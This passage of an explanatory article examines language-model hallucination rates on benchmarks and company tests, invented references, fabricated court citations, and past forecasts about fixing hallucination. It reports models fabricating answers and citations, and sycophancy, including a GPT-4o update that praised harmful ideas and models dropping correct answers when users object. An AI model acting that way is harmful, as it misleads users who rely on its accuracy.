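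Carbon's own settings show the same trade-off. Its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11% with more reasoning effort, which suggests that longer reasoning led it to attempt more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Part of the apparent progress may come from the revision of the test. Most models scored slightly lower on the new questions, but Argon's net score rose from 42 to 46 and its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely moved, from 51% to 50%. This may be because some official answers in the original test were wrong. Correct answers wrongly marked as errors would barely affect the rate of a model that often guesses and makes many real errors, but they could make up most of the recorded errors of a model as cautious as Argon. The revision also replaced some questions, so this explanation is uncertain, but when error rates are only a few percent, the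 quality of the answer key matters as much as the model.

It is less clear whether size makes models guess rather than decline to answer. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, argued that very large models never learn to say "I don't know". It listed hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has less than half as many parameters as DeepSeek's model. But these models come from different companies and were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Artificial Analysis (2025) had already found a counterexample. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with 405 billion parameters, had one of the lowest rates at the time, 51%, which put its net score above those of some larger models with more knowledge.

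An answer can contain fewer true statements for reasons other than caution. On a test of questions about software, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below GPT-6.1 Sol because it more often left out key facts. The two models hallucinated at about the same rate, so the omissions didn't obviously make GPT-6.2 Sol's answers more accurate.

### What the companies report

Companies have published hallucination rates for longer than Artificial Analysis has, usually on tests of their own. The best-known reversal appeared in the system card that OpenAI published with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, asks about public figures, and the rates are shares of all questions:

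| | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

Many reports took this to mean that reasoning models were getting worse. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more false ones. The PersonQA results fit this explanation, since o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, because it could answer more of the questions but was also much readier to guess. The smaller o4-mini could answer fewer questions than o1 and also guessed more.

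GPT-5 later hallucinated much less than o3 in ChatGPT conversations with browsing. Hallucination rates in summaries have fallen too. Vectara's leaderboard had GPT-5 above 10% in late 2025, and Voss reports 7% for GPT-5.4 in July 2026.

Google says that Gemini 4 Neon has its lowest hallucination rate yet. According to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the claim rests on internal tests in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Errors in a coding tool, such as inventing a function or misreporting what a program did, differ from errors on a quiz about law or medicine. The claim may well be true, but it can't be compared with the figures from AA-Omniscience.

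### Invented references and flattery

A Stanford study reported in November 2026 found that the newest models hardly ever invent references. According to the Russian journalist Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Owen Queen and a colleague chose 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. They then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026.

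Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished from the newer models, after about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple sums within six weeks of the paper that reported the problem, but a habit of describing Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. Three quirks had grown stronger, including sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

The result on references supports Kalai and Vempala's 2024 view that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent them. If it were necessary for calibrated models, the fault should have been harder to remove. The study doesn't show how the fault disappeared. Models might remember more titles or decline more requests, and developers have had years to train against prompts that appeared in well-known papers.

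Measured rates could be higher on new and harder prompts. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 often gave faulty references when it couldn't search, although that model is now a year old. Voss also cites October 2026 research by First Page Sage, in which the three lowest-ranked chatbot platforms got their citations wrong more often than their answers.

The rise in flattery complicates Gao and colleagues' view that fabrication is part of a general tendency to give users what they ask for. If that tendency were the whole explanation, invented references and flattery should decline together. Developers can apparently suppress one without the other, perhaps because a false reference is easier to check than excessive agreement. Users also tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model praise even harmful ideas. The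 company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings.

Flattery can produce falsehoods, for example when a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Tests like AA-Omniscience would miss this because the model answers each question once and no one objects to its answer.

### Why court cases rise while rates fall

Meanwhile, lawyers have filed more documents with invented citations. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court ordered two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 in penalties for briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight made-up quotations.

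These counts don't contradict the Stanford study, because a count of incidents depends on how much people use a tool as well as on how often it fails. Suppose a brief contains 20 citations and the model invents each one with probability e. The chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − e)^20.

At e = 2%, 33% of briefs would contain an invented citation, and at e = 0.5%, about 10% would. If better models reduced e from 2% to 0.5% while the number of briefs written with AI grew tenfold, the number of briefs with an invented citation would still nearly triple.

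The tracker's total can also only grow, since it is cumulative. Courts may rule months after a filing, and the lawyer may have used a free or outdated model, so a case from June 2026 is weak evidence about the best models of that month. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably become better at spotting invented citations, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed. A lower error rate might also make lawyers careless, because someone who has checked 50 references and found them all genuine has less reason to check the next one.

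A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, so most of these incidents happened because no one checked. A system that looked up every citation before showing it could prevent them even if the model's memory did not improve.

In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, ruling that they were Google's own statements. If other courts follow, wrong answers will cost the company more, and the best confidence threshold for answering rather than abstaining will rise.

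### The optimists' forecasts

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". This was wrong for closed-book questions, even if "by 2025" meant the end of that year, because GPT-5 was still giving false answers to about half the questions on AA-Omniscience. The forecast was much more accurate for short, simple questions with search, which GPT-5-thinking nearly always answered correctly.

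Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more cautious. The Associated Press reported in August 2023 that he expected the problem to be in a "much, much better place" within a year and a half to two years, and that he added "we won't still talk about these". Counting from that summer, the period ended in mid-2025. The second prediction clearly failed, since in September 2025 OpenAI published a paper on why models still hallucinate.

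The first part of Altman's forecast is harder to judge because he didn't say what would count as much better. OpenAI's reasoning models of April 2025 hallucinated more than o1 on the company's own tests, which counts against the forecast. GPT-5 then cut the share of incorrect claims in ChatGPT by almost two-thirds, but it came out in August 2025, just after the forecast period ended. The improvement seems to have come slightly late for people who used ChatGPT with browsing, and about a year late for hard questions without browsing.

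### The sceptics' forecasts

The same Associated Press article quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said of hallucination, "This isn't fixable." She saw a mismatch between what the technology does and what people want to use it for. Yann LeCun's argument about compounding errors led to a similar conclusion. In November 2026 Voss still described hallucination as built into how language models work.

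None of these claims has a deadline, so no single result can refute them. They remain unrefuted if they mean that errors will never reach exactly zero on every question, but that tells us little about how useful a model can be. The evidence is against them if they mean that the problem can't shrink much without a new kind of model. Without any tools, Argon was right in about 96% of the answers it gave to hard questions. It did this by withholding half of its answers, so a sceptic could reply that it avoided the problem instead of solving it. That objection is weaker against Fable 5.2, which declined or only partly answered 9% of the questions and was right on 79%.

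Bender's point about uses has proved more accurate than the claim that nothing can be fixed. The court cases arose because lawyers treated a text generator as a legal database.

Some sceptics set deadlines. In March 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly predicted that the year would bring "no robust solution to hallucinations". In December 2024, OpenAI's most advanced released model, o1, answered 44% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly. But Marcus's forecast covered only the next nine months, so it was a much weaker claim than that the problem will never be solved.

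### How the terms decide the outcome

Suppose someone had predicted in 2023 that hallucination would be below 5% by December 2026. On AA-Omniscience, the result depends on both the choice of rate and the choice of model:

| | Share of questions not answered correctly | Share of all questions | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 5% | 7% |
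| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 12% | 13% |

Argon meets the target on all three rates, and Fable meets it on none. Carbon narrowly meets it as a share of all questions, at 4.6%, but misses it on the other two rates. If the prediction required only that at least one model meet the target, it came true, but under that reading a program that always abstains would have fulfilled it in 2023.

The task and the tools matter just as much:

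| Task | Model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations, with browsing | GPT-5 | Incorrect claims | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA, with search | GPT-5-thinking | Questions not answered correctly | 4.9% |
| Summaries of supplied articles | GPT-5.4 | Summaries judged unfaithful | 7% |
| Hard questions, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claims with a false or unsupportive source | 30% |

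By these figures, the prediction was right for everyday chat and simple questions, slightly wrong for summaries and badly wrong for specialist research. Several of the models are a year old, so the prediction may now be right in some of the areas where it was wrong.

A testable forecast therefore needs a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum error rate, plus a fixed set of questions, a rule about tools and a date. For example, one could ask whether any public model will answer at least 75% of the revised AA-Omniscience correctly and at most 2% wrongly, without tools, by the end of 2027. Fable 5.2 already meets the accuracy condition and Argon roughly meets the error condition, but neither is close to meeting both.

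Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on written terms for a bet in December 2024. The bet lists ten tasks for AI to master by the end of 2027. One is to write short biographies without obvious hallucinations, and another is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. A system could meet the second condition by looking up every case before citing it, even if its underlying model still invented cases from memory. The condition therefore may not be stricter than the thresholds in the tables, even though it allows no invented cases.
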